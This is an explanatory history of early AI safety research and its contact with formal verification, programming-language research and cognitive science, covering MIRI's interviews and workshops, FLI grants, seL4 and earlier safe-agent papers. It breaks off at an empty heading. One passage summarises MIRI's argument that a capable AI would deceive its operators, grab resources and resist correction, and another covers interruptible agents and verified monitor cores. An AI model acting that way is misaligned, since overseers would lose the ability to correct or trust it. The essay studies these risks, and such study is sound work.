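# How early AI safety research engaged or ignored adjacent academic fields

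## Who the early safety researchers were and which fields lay close by

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. One branch began with the study of machines that did not yet exist and would be more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. From about 2000 to the late 2010s, many of the researchers in this branch worked outside university computer science departments, at small institutes and on internet forums. They worked on questions about proof, programs, rational choice and human values, subjects that already had specialists in universities.

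Relations between the two groups have long been strained. Some academics complain that safety researchers reinvent known methods, and some safety researchers complain that academics refused for years to take the danger seriously. Poor relations can also slow research, because people who do not know the results of nearby fields can spend years on a solved problem. AI as a whole has benefited from contact with other subjects. *Research priorities*, a 2015 document on the aims of AI research, traces successes in speech recognition and image classification partly to theoretical frameworks that AI shared with statistics, control theory and neuroscience.

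### The organisations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the oldest of them. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, according to its entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. Yudkowsky was twenty at the founding, self-taught and without a university degree. He had wanted to speed up the arrival of AI, but then grew worried about what a very capable system might do. According to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later gave MIRI millions of dollars, the institute was writing publicly and in depth about that worry as early as 2001. For years afterwards, MIRI's staff mostly wrote for the public, tried to win over intellectuals and co-hosted the Singularity Summit conference.

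Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 and drew in people from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. It began with three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and peaked at about 40 staff just before the pandemic, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) by Anders Sandberg, a long-time member. Until 2016 about 60 percent of its money came from the Oxford Martin School, which funds interdisciplinary research at the university, and the rest came equally from the reinsurer Amlin and private donors. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024.

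Early safety research was not wholly outside academia, since FHI belonged to a university. Sandberg recalls that its early members felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise, sometimes on less relevant topics to pay the bills. But FHI was part of the philosophy faculty and at first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. It hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

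In November 2006 FHI also helped start a group blog, Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky wrote prolifically. LessWrong grew out of it in 2009 as a forum for essays on reasoning, AI and other topics. Anyone could post there without peer review, and readers replied within hours. A more selective offshoot for technical work, the Alignment Forum, opened in 2018. A good deal of early safety research appeared only on these two sites.

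MIRI turned to full-time technical research in 2013. Its director at the time, Luke Muehlhauser, had published on technological forecasting and the cognitive science of rationality, according to the Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser*. Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, succeeded him in 2015. The institute spent $1.65 million that year. In 2016 Open Philanthropy described it as outside mainstream academia and worried that its staff, apart from one recent hire, had very little practical experience with machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data.

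That same year Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer science professor and co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) there. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) describes a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, with collaborators at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. Six of the seven collaborators were computer scientists, and the other, Tom Griffiths, was a professor of psychology and cognitive science. The foundation knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was as focused as Russell on the risks of advanced AI.

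The field was tiny. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that total spending was $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at FHI and MIRI. By 2016 it was perhaps $6.6 million, spread over more than 50 organisations, many of them new to the subject and funded through a single round of grants. MIRI still had the largest technical group, with seven research fellows, and Google DeepMind probably came next, with three or four people. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a data-based history from 2026, lists 323 events in the field's growth, only five of them before 2013. However, it dates MIRI's founding five years too late, so it omits the institute's first years.

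Such counts depend on how one defines the field. AI Impacts included only projects whose staff said they were working on the risk from superintelligent machines, or whom others in the field identified as doing so. It left out ordinary computer science work on verification and control because the relevance and budgets of that work were too hard to assess. An essay on the EA Forum, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, instead credits universities with useful work done for other reasons. The essay names nine academic contributions, concedes that the list is unsystematic, and suggests that the disagreement may depend on how far general skill in AI research carries over to safety. Under the narrow definition, academia is nearly absent before 2015, partly because that definition excludes most of it.

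### The problem they set themselves

The early researchers wanted to know how to make a machine more capable than people act as its makers intend. The problem now goes by the name of alignment. MIRI's fullest statement of it came in December 2014, when the institute announced a research agenda in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In the agenda itself, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Benja Fallenstein start from the observation that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A very capable machine would therefore have reason to acquire resources that people are using, to deceive its operators and to resist their attempts to correct it, whatever its goal happened to be and without any human-like lust for power. They divide the task into three questions:

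- How can one build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it receives?
- How can one state beneficial goals formally?
- How can one make sure that the agent helps its programmers to improve it, given that the first version will contain mistakes?

An experiment from 2002 shows why Soares and Fallenstein did not trust testing alone. The engineers Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, to search for a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. The algorithm found a circuit that used the tracks on the board as a crude radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The output looked right, but the device was not an oscillator. A simulation that contained only the parts the engineers thought relevant would never have produced this solution. Soares and Fallenstein expected a superhuman machine to find stranger shortcuts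 in the real world, so before anyone relied on a system, they wanted a formal account of why it should behave well.

MIRI's model for such an account was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the tree of possible moves and works backwards from the outcomes. Nobody can build the whole tree, but the idea explains what practical chess programs approximate. MIRI hoped to find a similar ideal for reasoning in general. The resulting research, called agent foundations, studies how an ideal agent should reason, decide and trust its successors. That ambition took MIRI towards logic, probability and decision theory and away from machine learning, where most of the progress in AI was happening.

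In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant from MIRI, apparently Muehlhauser, explains the turn to technical work partly by the need to start "since no one else will". MIRI's research agenda made this a criterion for choosing problems. In a revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein limit themselves to problems that are tractable, specific to alignment, unsafe to delegate to machines, and "uncrowded", meaning that few people were working on them and ordinary AI research might never solve them. They call program verification "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs but leave it out, mainly because "a vibrant community" was already studying it. For decision theory, they credit earlier philosophers and statisticians, from Pascal to David Lewis and Judea Pearl, but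 argue that none of them had supplied the particular account of "what would happen if" that a machine would need.

So at least some of the distance was deliberate, and there is a reasonable case for it, since a handful of people with under two million dollars a year should not duplicate the work of whole departments. But nobody can judge a problem uncrowded without knowing who already works on it, perhaps under another name. A small team with few academic contacts was badly placed to make that judgment for half a dozen subjects at once.

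Universities gave early AI safety research little help. Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a track record and a clear place in a discipline, and that FHI began with none of these. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

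### The neighbouring fields

**Formal verification** means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Testing a sorting program covers only the lists that someone tries, while a proof covers every possible list. Researchers often write such proofs in a proof assistant, software that checks each step. Formal verification is relevant to people who distrust testing, but a proof guarantees only what the specification states, and nobody has a specification of what human beings want.

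**Programming-language research** studies how to design languages, how to define exactly what a program means, and how to rule out whole classes of error before a program runs. One part of the field, program synthesis, generates programs from a specification or from examples. Synthesis researchers soon encounter programs that fit all the examples but do the wrong thing on every other input, a problem similar to the one with the oscillator. The field also offers ways to reason about programs that write or change other programs, as a self-improving machine would.

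**Cognitive science** studies how minds perceive, learn, reason and decide, using experiments on people and computer models of thought. A machine meant to serve human wishes has to learn what they are, and cognitive scientists have worked on inverse planning, which means inferring what someone wants and believes from what they do. They also study how people err, which matters because a machine that treated every mistake as a preference would learn the wrong values. CHAI's planned topics in 2016 included human inconsistency and the limits of human computation.

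Mathematical logic, philosophy and game theory were just as closely related to early safety research. Since the 1930s, logicians had studied what a formal system can prove about itself. Philosophers had argued over rational choice and the nature of value, and game theorists had analysed what agents should do when the outcome depends on one another's choices.

### Four ways to repeat earlier work

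Safety research can come to resemble older work in several ways. Borrowing means knowingly using another field's result and crediting it. Rediscovery means reaching a published result without knowing of it. Renaming means giving a new term to an idea that already has an established one. Extension means adding something new to an earlier result, whether or not the author knew of it at the start. These labels can overlap, since someone who rediscovers an idea will usually have to invent a name for it.

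Classifying a case requires an earlier publication, a close comparison showing that the content is the same, and some sign of what the later authors knew. In an invented example, a forum member asks in 2012 how a machine should choose among 100 offers that arrive one at a time in random order, when it can compare each offer only with earlier ones and can't return to one it has refused. She proves that the machine has the best chance of getting the best offer if it refuses the first 37 and then takes the next one that is better than all of them. She calls this the patience rule and cites nobody.

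Statisticians had published the rule by the early 1960s as the solution to what they call the secretary problem. Her rule does match theirs, though this takes some checking. If she had asked for the best result on average, the machine should usually commit sooner, and the same story would cover two different theorems. It is still unclear whether she knew of the earlier work. If a reader points out the precedent and she answers that she had never heard of it, the result is a rediscovery. If her first draft credits a statistics textbook for the rule, she was borrowing, and a careless edit lost the credit. The patience rule is a renaming in either case. If she also proves what the machine should do when whoever makes the offers can read its code, and nobody has published that before, the new part is an extension.

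A missing citation is weak evidence that a writer didn't know a field. Writers leave out what they take to be common knowledge, and they may leave out work they know but consider irrelevant. Forum posts also carry fewer references than journal articles, even when the same person writes both. MIRI's list of open problems, for example, omitted verification, but Soares and Fallenstein had explained why in print. A citation doesn't prove early knowledge either, since a referee or friend may have suggested it after the authors had worked everything out themselves. Drafts, acknowledgements, comment threads, interviews and the authors' training are better evidence. Where none of it survives, it is unclear whether an idea that matches earlier work was borrowed or rediscovered.

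The surviving evidence also makes rediscoveries by safety researchers easier to find than rediscoveries by academics. When someone comments on a public forum post that its idea is already known, the comment stays attached to the post. In academia, a referee usually points this out in a confidential report, and the author adds the missing citation before the paper is published. A raw count of rediscoveries would therefore make the forums look worse than they were.

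## How contact was sought: interviews, workshops and grants

### The interviews

While director of MIRI, Luke Muehlhauser published 70 interviews with specialists on its blog, 16 in the second half of 2013 and 54 in 2014. He explains why in the strategy part of MIRI's *2013 in review* (2014). He wanted to test the institute's assumptions on people who might disagree, to learn about other fields, and to get to know researchers who might one day help. Each interview also took only a few hours of staff time, while even a short analytical blog post took between 5 and 25.

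MIRI's newsletters and blog list the names and fields of all 16 guests from 2013 and of the guests in 39 later interviews. A few of those later interviews may date from early 2015. Some guests fit more than one field, so the grouping by field below is rough.

| Main field | 2013 (16 interviews) | Later (39 interviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, automated reasoning, programming languages, security and control systems | 2 | 17 |
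| AI, machine learning and robotics | 5 | 9 |
| Mathematics, physics, computing theory and hardware | 4 | 7 |
| Economics and philosophy | 3 | 0 |
| Brain research | 0 | 3 |
| Other | 2 | 3 |

The largest group, 19 of the 55, worked on making software and machines dependable. MIRI's interviewees in this group included Benjamin Pierce, who studies programming languages at the University of Pennsylvania, and Johann Schumann, who works on reliable software at NASA. Muehlhauser had already talked to many people who worked on program verification by the time MIRI's 2014 agenda left that work to others. He had far less contact with cognitive science. The closest to a cognitive scientist was Paul Rosenbloom, who builds computer models of the whole mind, and John Fox had trained in experimental psychology before he moved into medical software. Nick Beckstead, who had just finished a doctorate on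 the ethics of future generations, seems to have been the only guest trained mainly in philosophy.

Guests in MIRI's interviews mostly talked about their own work. In a newsletter, Muehlhauser (2014) announced interviews with Robert Constable on programming methods that guarantee correctness, Toby Walsh on the computer science of voting, and Nik Weaver on paradoxes of rational agency. He opened his interview with Lyle Ungar, a machine learning researcher, with a forecasting project funded by an American intelligence agency. He also asked at least one guest, the secure software expert Greg Morrisett, about MIRI's own position. Morrisett said he agreed completely with a MIRI post on why mathematical proofs improve safety without guaranteeing it.

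Muehlhauser admits that the 2013 interviews changed MIRI's views very little. Morrisett's answers weakly confirmed what the institute already assumed, and the conversations about computer chips and automated reasoning led to small adjustments. Muehlhauser did think many of the interviews had started useful relationships. He cut the series back halfway through 2014 because the returns seemed to be diminishing, according to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015).

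Several interviewees later worked on AI safety, but most of them had started before Muehlhauser interviewed them. Benja Fallenstein, whom MIRI hired in April 2014, was already working on one of its research problems. The AI researchers Laurent Orseau and Bas Steunebrink had each co-written papers on closely related questions by 2012. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University, who proves that computer-controlled machines behave safely, is more likely to have been drawn in by his interview. He spoke to MIRI in 2014 and won an AI safety grant the following year, but there is no evidence that the interview led to the grant.

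### Earlier dialogues

Before the interviews, Muehlhauser had tried a more argumentative format. In January 2012 he began a public exchange with Ben Goertzel, who chaired an AI company and had founded a conference series on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) starts with a list of points both men accept, such as the danger that powerful technologies pose to humanity, and then covers their disagreements. Muehlhauser reused a tidied version of the list with Pei Wang, another researcher in the same small field. Goertzel and Wang already expected machines to match human intelligence within the century, so the dialogues did little to reach AI researchers who found the subject eccentric.

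Alexander Kruel, a member of LessWrong, emailed questions about the risks of AI to a range of researchers and posted their answers. Eray Özkural, an AI researcher, commented on the forum that MIRI was useful in drawing attention to ethics, and that most of the engineers he had met took little interest in the consequences of their work.

Sometimes an academic initiated contact. John Baez, a mathematician at the University of California, Riverside, interviewed Yudkowsky for his website. In December 2013 Baez attended a MIRI workshop and wrote two posts about it. MIRI recommends the posts in *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013). Muehlhauser interviewed Baez soon afterwards.

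### The workshops

MIRI's workshops took more of guests' time and effort than an interview did. At the first, in November 2012, four researchers met for a week and developed the core of a paper on how a system could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Encouraged by this, MIRI held five more in 2013. Each opened with a day or two of tutorials on open problems, and then the group tried to solve some of them. The April workshop lasted three weeks and had 12 participants, only five of whom stayed throughout. The other four workshops lasted a week each and had between 8 and 13 participants.

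In the technical research section of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser describes who attended the institute's workshops. From June to December 2013, MIRI received 227 serious applications and considered 60 of the applicants promising. Twenty-three of these 60 attended a workshop that year, and about half of the 23 had had little or no previous contact with the institute. In all, 35 researchers took part. Fifteen had doctorates: nine in mathematics, four in computer science, one in cognitive science, and one in philosophy and computer science jointly. Only three held university posts at assistant professor level or above, and almost all the participants were under 30.

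Muehlhauser acknowledged that more experienced people would probably know more about related results and formal tools, and would be better at writing papers for peer review. He had looked for related results himself and found earlier academic work on every open problem that Yudkowsky had described. The precedents included work by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport in 1966 and research on "adjustable autonomy", the question of when a machine should act by itself and when it should defer to a person. He thought none of this work had solved MIRI's problems.

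By early 2014 Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, knew of precedents in at least half a dozen fields. That makes it hard to accuse the institute of ignoring academia altogether, but finding precedents after the fact does not show what Yudkowsky had read when he first posed the problems. Muehlhauser concluded from the precedents that academics could work on many of these questions as ordinary mathematics, philosophy or computer science, without any mention of AI risk. But he believed that researchers who had safety in mind made much more progress, because the others could spend all day on something close to the problem and produce nothing useful for it. The top researchers he approached most often complained that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or too unclear to follow without more effort than they cared to make. He gives his recorded conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student,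 as an example.

The workshops produced papers quickly. In April, participants improved earlier work by the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire, which became a paper on how programs that can read each other's code might cooperate. After the same meeting, Yudkowsky heavily revised another paper on machines that build their own successors. The December workshop led to seven short technical reports. Muehlhauser estimated that MIRI published about as much technical safety research in 2013 as in the previous 13 years together. However, MIRI released most of it itself, so few outside specialists would have come across it in a journal or at a conference.

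MIRI also recruited staff from the workshops. It hired two participants from 2013, Fallenstein and Nate Soares, in April 2014, and LaVictoire in March 2015. Soares had prepared for his first workshop by studying from a reading list on MIRI's website. In 2014 MIRI held only one workshop, for past participants, and helped mathematicians and computer scientists start 14 local groups around the world to study its agenda. About 85 people attended at least one meeting. In May 2015 MIRI organised a conference on decision theory with Cambridge's philosophy department and Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and six introductory workshops followed that summer.

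MIRI's *Research Workshops*, a list of events and participants up to 2018, includes a few academics who met MIRI's staff in person and later wrote with them. Jan Leike came to the November 2013 workshop in Oxford from the University of Freiburg. In 2016 he published a paper with Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor of MIRI on a long-standing problem in game theory. FHI hired him that year, and he later moved to DeepMind. Ramana Kumar came to the same workshop from Cambridge and later worked with Fallenstein on theorem proving. Ben Levinstein, an Oxford philosopher, attended a 2015 workshop on decision theory and later wrote a paper with Soares.

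By 2016 the workshops were drawing different people. In April eight people, including researchers from MIT, Cambridge and Stanford, met to discuss type theory and formal verification. In May and June MIRI and FHI ran a 22-day series of talks and workshops in Berkeley for more than 50 people from 25 institutions. From August MIRI also held workshops, with about ten people at each, for those with a background in machine learning, the field where critics had found its staff weakest. These came three years after the first round of workshops.

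### The 2015 grants

In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser announced that the institute would leave most outreach to Stuart Russell and to groups at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT. The group at MIT was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit run by volunteers. In January 2015 it held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico, after which Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI invited proposals for a first round of grants totalling about $6 million. By the end of March about 300 research groups had applied, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015).

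Open Philanthropy followed the selection closely, decided that Musk's money would not cover all the good proposals, and added $1,186,000 (*Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015). FLI funded 37 projects with about $7.1 million. That was about four times what AI Impacts estimates the whole field spent in 2014, although FLI spread the payments over up to three years. Open Philanthropy described the programme as the first explicitly intended to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety.

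The programme had some problems typical of a first attempt. Some applicants were unsure which research was eligible. The rules limited overheads, the share of a grant that a university keeps for its running costs, to 15 percent, and applicants didn't know whether to negotiate this with their universities. FLI told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to be funded. Some strong applicants from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected this was partly because the applications were long and the sums modest. It thought this might also explain why the winning projects included relatively little deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI.

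Open Philanthropy's account and the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* together describe 24 of the 37 projects. Eight were mainly about machine learning and robotics, and eight about ethics, law, economics and policy. Four were about interactions among many people or machines, such as trading, privacy and group decisions. MIRI and Steunebrink's group in Switzerland each had a project on machines that improve or reason about themselves. The last two were on verification and theorem proving. The other 13 projects may have had a different mix, so the smaller fields could have received more grants than this count suggests.

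The two grants for verification and theorem proving went to people MIRI already knew. Platzer and his student Nathan Fulton used one grant to develop a logic for machines that combine software with moving parts, so that a separate program could check the finished proofs. Kumar used the other to study how a machine could stay safe while able to change its own code.

Programming languages played a smaller part in these projects. Percy Liang's grant at Stanford supported a paper with Martin Rinard, who works on programming languages and compilers at MIT. Their system interprets a sentence only when all the models that fit its training data agree on the meaning, and otherwise reports that the meaning is uncertain.

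Cognitive scientists mostly took part by co-authoring work funded by other people's grants. Noah Goodman of Stanford worked with Owain Evans of FHI on how a machine could learn people's preferences from behaviour that is often ignorant or inconsistent. Tom Griffiths joined members of Russell's team for a study of robots that infer their human partner's goal. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene wrote about ethics in machines with the computer scientist Francesca Rossi. These collaborations brought cognitive science into research on human values when MIRI's workshops included little of it.

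The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counts 43 peer-reviewed papers from the grants by the end of 2016, though its list also includes some working papers. Six items on the list come from MIRI's grant, more than from any other project. Some of the academic papers look like the recipients' usual research. Stefano Ermon's group at Stanford, for example, published on using hash functions to estimate probabilities, which FLI links to safety on the grounds that such methods might make AI systems easier to verify. Other grants opened new lines of research. Russell's group introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine work towards the same goal, but only the person knows the goal at the start.

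### Where the channels overlapped

It is hard to credit a person's later work to one channel, because the same people appear in several. Muehlhauser interviewed Steunebrink in 2013, MIRI invited him to its Oxford workshop that November, and FLI funded him in 2015. Steunebrink then wrote a paper on self-improving machines with Kristinn Thórisson, another of MIRI's interview guests. The workshops are the most plausible source of hires and joint papers with MIRI, since a week in the same room gave people time to start a proof together. The grants reached professors with students and laboratories, whom the workshops had mostly failed to attract. But Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the winning projects would have found money elsewhere, so the 43 papers cannot all be credited to the programme. No joint paper can be traced to an interview alone.

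Being part of a university may have made it easier for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) to work with the AI company Google DeepMind. By 2016 the two groups were meeting every week and holding monthly seminars, alternately in Oxford and London, according to FHI's *Annual Review 2016*. Stuart Armstrong of FHI wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents* with Orseau, who had moved to DeepMind since his interview with MIRI. The paper explores ways to let people repeatedly interrupt a machine that learns from rewards without the interruptions changing what it learns to do. They presented it at a major conference on reasoning under uncertainty, and more than a hundred media articles mentioned it.

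FHI does not attribute this to its place at Oxford. London is close by, and Orseau had been writing about related questions for years, which may also explain it. Taylor and Fallenstein of MIRI presented their game theory paper at the same conference, but with Leike, then a research associate at FHI, so the paper does not show how MIRI would have fared there alone. The evidence that Oxford helped with money is firmer. FHI researchers kept applying for academic grants, and in 2016 they won part of a Leverhulme Trust grant for a new AI centre at Cambridge.

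## Formal verification and safety engineering

Several of Muehlhauser's interviewees worked professionally on proving programs correct. They could tell MIRI what such a proof can establish, how much work it takes and how much it does not cover.

### What a proof covers

Suppose a program has to find the largest number in a list. It starts with a record of 0, reads the numbers one by one, and replaces the record whenever a number is larger. It then reports the record. The specification requires the reported number to be at least as large as every number in the list.

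The proof goes through the program in the same order. At the start the program has read nothing, so the record is trivially at least as large as every number read so far. Suppose this is true at some point and the program reads another number. If the new number is larger than the record, it becomes the record and is larger than every number before it. If not, the old record is still at least as large as every number read. The statement therefore stays true after each step, so it is true at the end, however long the list is.

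But suppose someone runs the program on three freezer temperatures: −18, −20 and −17 degrees. It reports 0, a temperature that nobody measured. Zero is higher than all three numbers, so the program meets its specification, and the proof contains no mistake. The specification is missing a requirement that the answer come from the list. If that requirement is added, the proof fails at the first step, because 0 may not be in the list. The engineer can then fix the program by starting the record at the first number.

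Engineers distinguish verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"), as Platzer told Muehlhauser in *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014). MIRI knew the difference, and used an example from cryptography in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), the post that Morrisett agreed with. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could break his encryption system only by factoring a very large number. People came to call such systems "provably secure", a term that MIRI considered misleading. Rabin's proof offers no protection against someone who finds a fast way to factor, or who steals the key.

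### The cost of proof: seL4

The best-known large program with such a proof is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls access to the processor and memory. Gerwin Klein led the team that finished the proof in 2009, the first computer-checked proof for a general-purpose kernel. He told MIRI in 2014 that seL4 had about 10,000 lines of C code, compared with a few million for Linux. The team kept it small by moving everything it could out of the kernel, including file systems, networking and the software that runs devices.

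*Paper Notes* (Lin, 2026), a summary of the team's original paper, gives more exact figures: about 8,700 lines of C, 600 lines of lower-level code, 200,000 lines of proof and 11 person-years of work specific to seL4. There are roughly 23 lines of proof for each line of C. A figure of 20 person-years also circulates, though microkerneldude, a blog about such kernels, calls the usual summary of the effort "quite incorrect". The total depends largely on whether it includes the general tools the team had to build first. The proof assumes that the hardware works and that the compiler correctly translates C into machine instructions.

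According to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), an ordinary kernel is typically about a thousand times larger than seL4. At the same rate, its proof would take about 11,000 person-years. Klein thought it unlikely that anyone would verify a comparable program that had not been designed for verification. He also said that once his team had proved that the C code matched a simpler description of the kernel, it could prove further properties from the description alone. The proof of integrity, which means that no component can change data it has no right to change, took a twentieth of the original effort. The group behind seL4 now aims to verify a full operating system, LionsOS, as Trustworthy Systems' *Formal methods* explains.

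### What the specialists told MIRI

Platzer had the strongest evidence that proofs catch mistakes that careful engineers miss. His program KeYmaera proves statements about machines that combine software with physical motion, such as trains and aircraft. A colleague used it to check the controllers of a robot for surgery at the base of the skull. The robot's developers had followed the best current standards and scrutinised their work, but the colleague found two subtle flaws, including a timing error caused by the system's inertia.

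Platzer also told Muehlhauser about a ground robot that kept colliding with obstacles. Its controller treated every obstacle as stationary, so Platzer's group advised the developers to allow for moving ones. The robot still collided because the controller did not allow for something racing out from behind a corner. Platzer's own verified controller kept away from narrow doorways, which his postdocs first thought was too cautious. Its model included no rule about corners, but it allowed obstacles to move anywhere, so the proof succeeded only if the robot slowed down where it could not see. Platzer warned that a mistake in the model would have given him "a true, undeniable proof, which just does not apply to reality".

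The specialists worried at least as much about specifications as about code. In Muehlhauser's *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems* (2014), Schumann guesses that any reasonably complex program has at least as many errors in its specification as in its code. In his experience, a logical formula longer than five lines very probably contains an error. Platzer had worked on ACAS X, a new American system for preventing collisions between aircraft. Beyond the simple-sounding goal of "no collisions ever", its designers had to decide how to discourage needless manoeuvres and how to model the pilots. Even after years of skilled work on the system, Platzer saw an interim version that was optimal by its stated goals but "just not what anybody would want".

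Emil Vassev, who worked on software for the American and European space agencies, described the limits of formal verification in Muehlhauser's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*. He said engineers could formalise anything they could measure or express as a function, such as a rule that a car slows to 20 miles an hour near a school, but not ethics, feelings or cultural differences. Size was another limit, because model checking, a popular kind of verification, examines every state a system can reach, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of parts. Ten components with ten states each have ten billion combinations.

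Muehlhauser wanted to know how much this work improves safety. Vassev said his intuition was that formal methods and testing together might give "up to 99% safety guarantee". Schumann knew of no experiment that compared verified systems with conventionally built ones, and thought a fair one would be very hard to run.

For systems that reason or learn, the answers were more discouraging. Klein accepted that engineers might make such a system safe if they could show that its reasoning was sound and explore what it would conclude in the situations they expected. They don't have to foresee everything. A self-driving car, for example, can brake for any object in its path without knowing whether it is an animal or a child. But he said that nobody can verify that a system is safe if its behaviour is truly unexpected, because nobody knows what it will do.

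### A small verified core

The interviews also gave MIRI a reason for hope, since engineers do not need to prove every part of a system correct. Schumann gave the example of a program that finds the prime factors of a large number. The program is complicated, but anyone can check its answer by multiplying the factors. An engineer can therefore leave the program unverified, prove a tiny checker correct, and run the checker on every answer. Schumann's group at NASA used this approach for a program that wrote aerospace software. Large, unproved components produced the code and the safety proofs, and a small component checked the proofs.

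Platzer later rebuilt KeYmaera along these lines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* (2018), the correctness of every result now depends on about 2,000 lines of code, down from 66,000. Klein described a similar arrangement for drones, in which a complex controller flies the aircraft while a simple, verified one monitors it. If the aircraft leaves its safe limits, the simple controller takes over and lands it or flies it home.

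MIRI hoped advanced AI could be built in a similar way. Most of the system could rely on search, learning and guesswork too complicated to verify, while a small verified core would allow only actions or changes that came with a proof of safety. This explains how MIRI could take proofs seriously without ever expecting to prove a whole system correct.

The hope for a verified core faces three difficulties. A drone's safe limits are easy to state in terms of height and position, but nobody can write similar limits for a machine that advises governments or designs medicines. A machine that rewrites its own core would also have to trust proofs about its successor, which Löb's theorem makes difficult. Finally, the core has to be part of the design from the start. In the 2013 strategy conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy, a MIRI participant expected the fastest route to general AI to be "some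 massive kluge of machine learning", very different from a system designed for safety.

### Earlier work on safe agents

Academic computer scientists had written about the safety of artificial agents well before MIRI's technical research began. In December 1993, *IEEE Computer* published the first part of Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, on what Asimov's fictional rules for robots imply for information technology. Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics* (1994) formalized one of those rules. It describes a software agent that is told to reduce disk use below 90 percent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

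Weld and Etzioni gave the agent two kinds of rule. Under a "dont-disturb" rule, a condition that holds at the start must still hold after each action in the plan, even if a human orders otherwise. The agent need not repair violations that already existed, so no set of these rules can contradict itself. A "restore" rule requires the agent only to clean up by the end, for example by compressing files again after reading them, and human orders override it.

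Before the agent adds an action to its plan, it compares each effect of the action with each dont-disturb rule. If it finds a conflict, it has four options:

- The harmful condition already existed at the start, so the agent may go ahead.
- The effect occurs only in certain circumstances, and the agent makes sure that they do not arise.
- The agent removes the harm in some other way, for example by backing up a file before deleting it.
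- The agent rejects the action and looks for another.

The test is fast, but Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows everything about its surroundings, that nothing else changes them, and that every action has a predictable result. They presented the paper as a "call to arms" and listed these assumptions among the problems left to solve.

*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), by Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory, applies formal verification to agents that learn. Gordon represents an agent's plan as a finite set of states and rules for moving between them. Engineers verify the plan before they release the agent. Whenever the agent changes its plan in response to experience, it verifies the plan again, and if the check fails, it repairs the plan or chooses a different change. In her running example, two planetary rovers and a lander pass samples to one another, so a change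 in one vehicle's plan can disrupt the other two.

Full verification takes too long for a machine that must react quickly, so Gordon found two ways to avoid it. She proved that certain kinds of change always preserve certain kinds of safety property, so the agent can skip reverification after making them. For other changes, she wrote algorithms that recheck only what the change could have affected. One algorithm ran up to half a billion times faster than standard verification. Her agents were far simpler than the machines MIRI had in mind, but her question of how a machine can change itself without losing its safety guarantees was close to the centre of MIRI's later research.

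MIRI's publications show that it knew of this line of work by August 2013, though it may have known earlier. In *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), Muehlhauser cites a 2006 publication by Spears (formerly Gordon), along with work on verified kernels and rail control. He also quotes a 1993 warning by John Fox that a proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee hazards, and thanks Fox for comments. In May 2014 he mentioned Weld and Etzioni in a question to Schumann.

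From at least 2013, MIRI's distance from formal verification was an informed choice. Its *Groundwork for AGI Safety Engineering* (2014) quotes a US Air Force report according to which a lack of verification methods was keeping highly autonomous systems out of use. In the same paper, MIRI says it nevertheless chose to work on requirements, meaning what anyone should want from a very capable machine in the first place, "rather than building on the formal verification literature".

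Verification is therefore a weak example of rediscovery. Weld and Etzioni had described by 1994 how a machine can do harm by following an order too literally, but their agent has no reason to resist its rules or deceive its owner, the dangers that concerned MIRI. AI safety research also had some influence on engineering. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *Autonomous Systems and Safety* (2017), recommended Muehlhauser's "excellent essay" on transparency to readers interested in technical standards.

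### Safety as a property of the whole system

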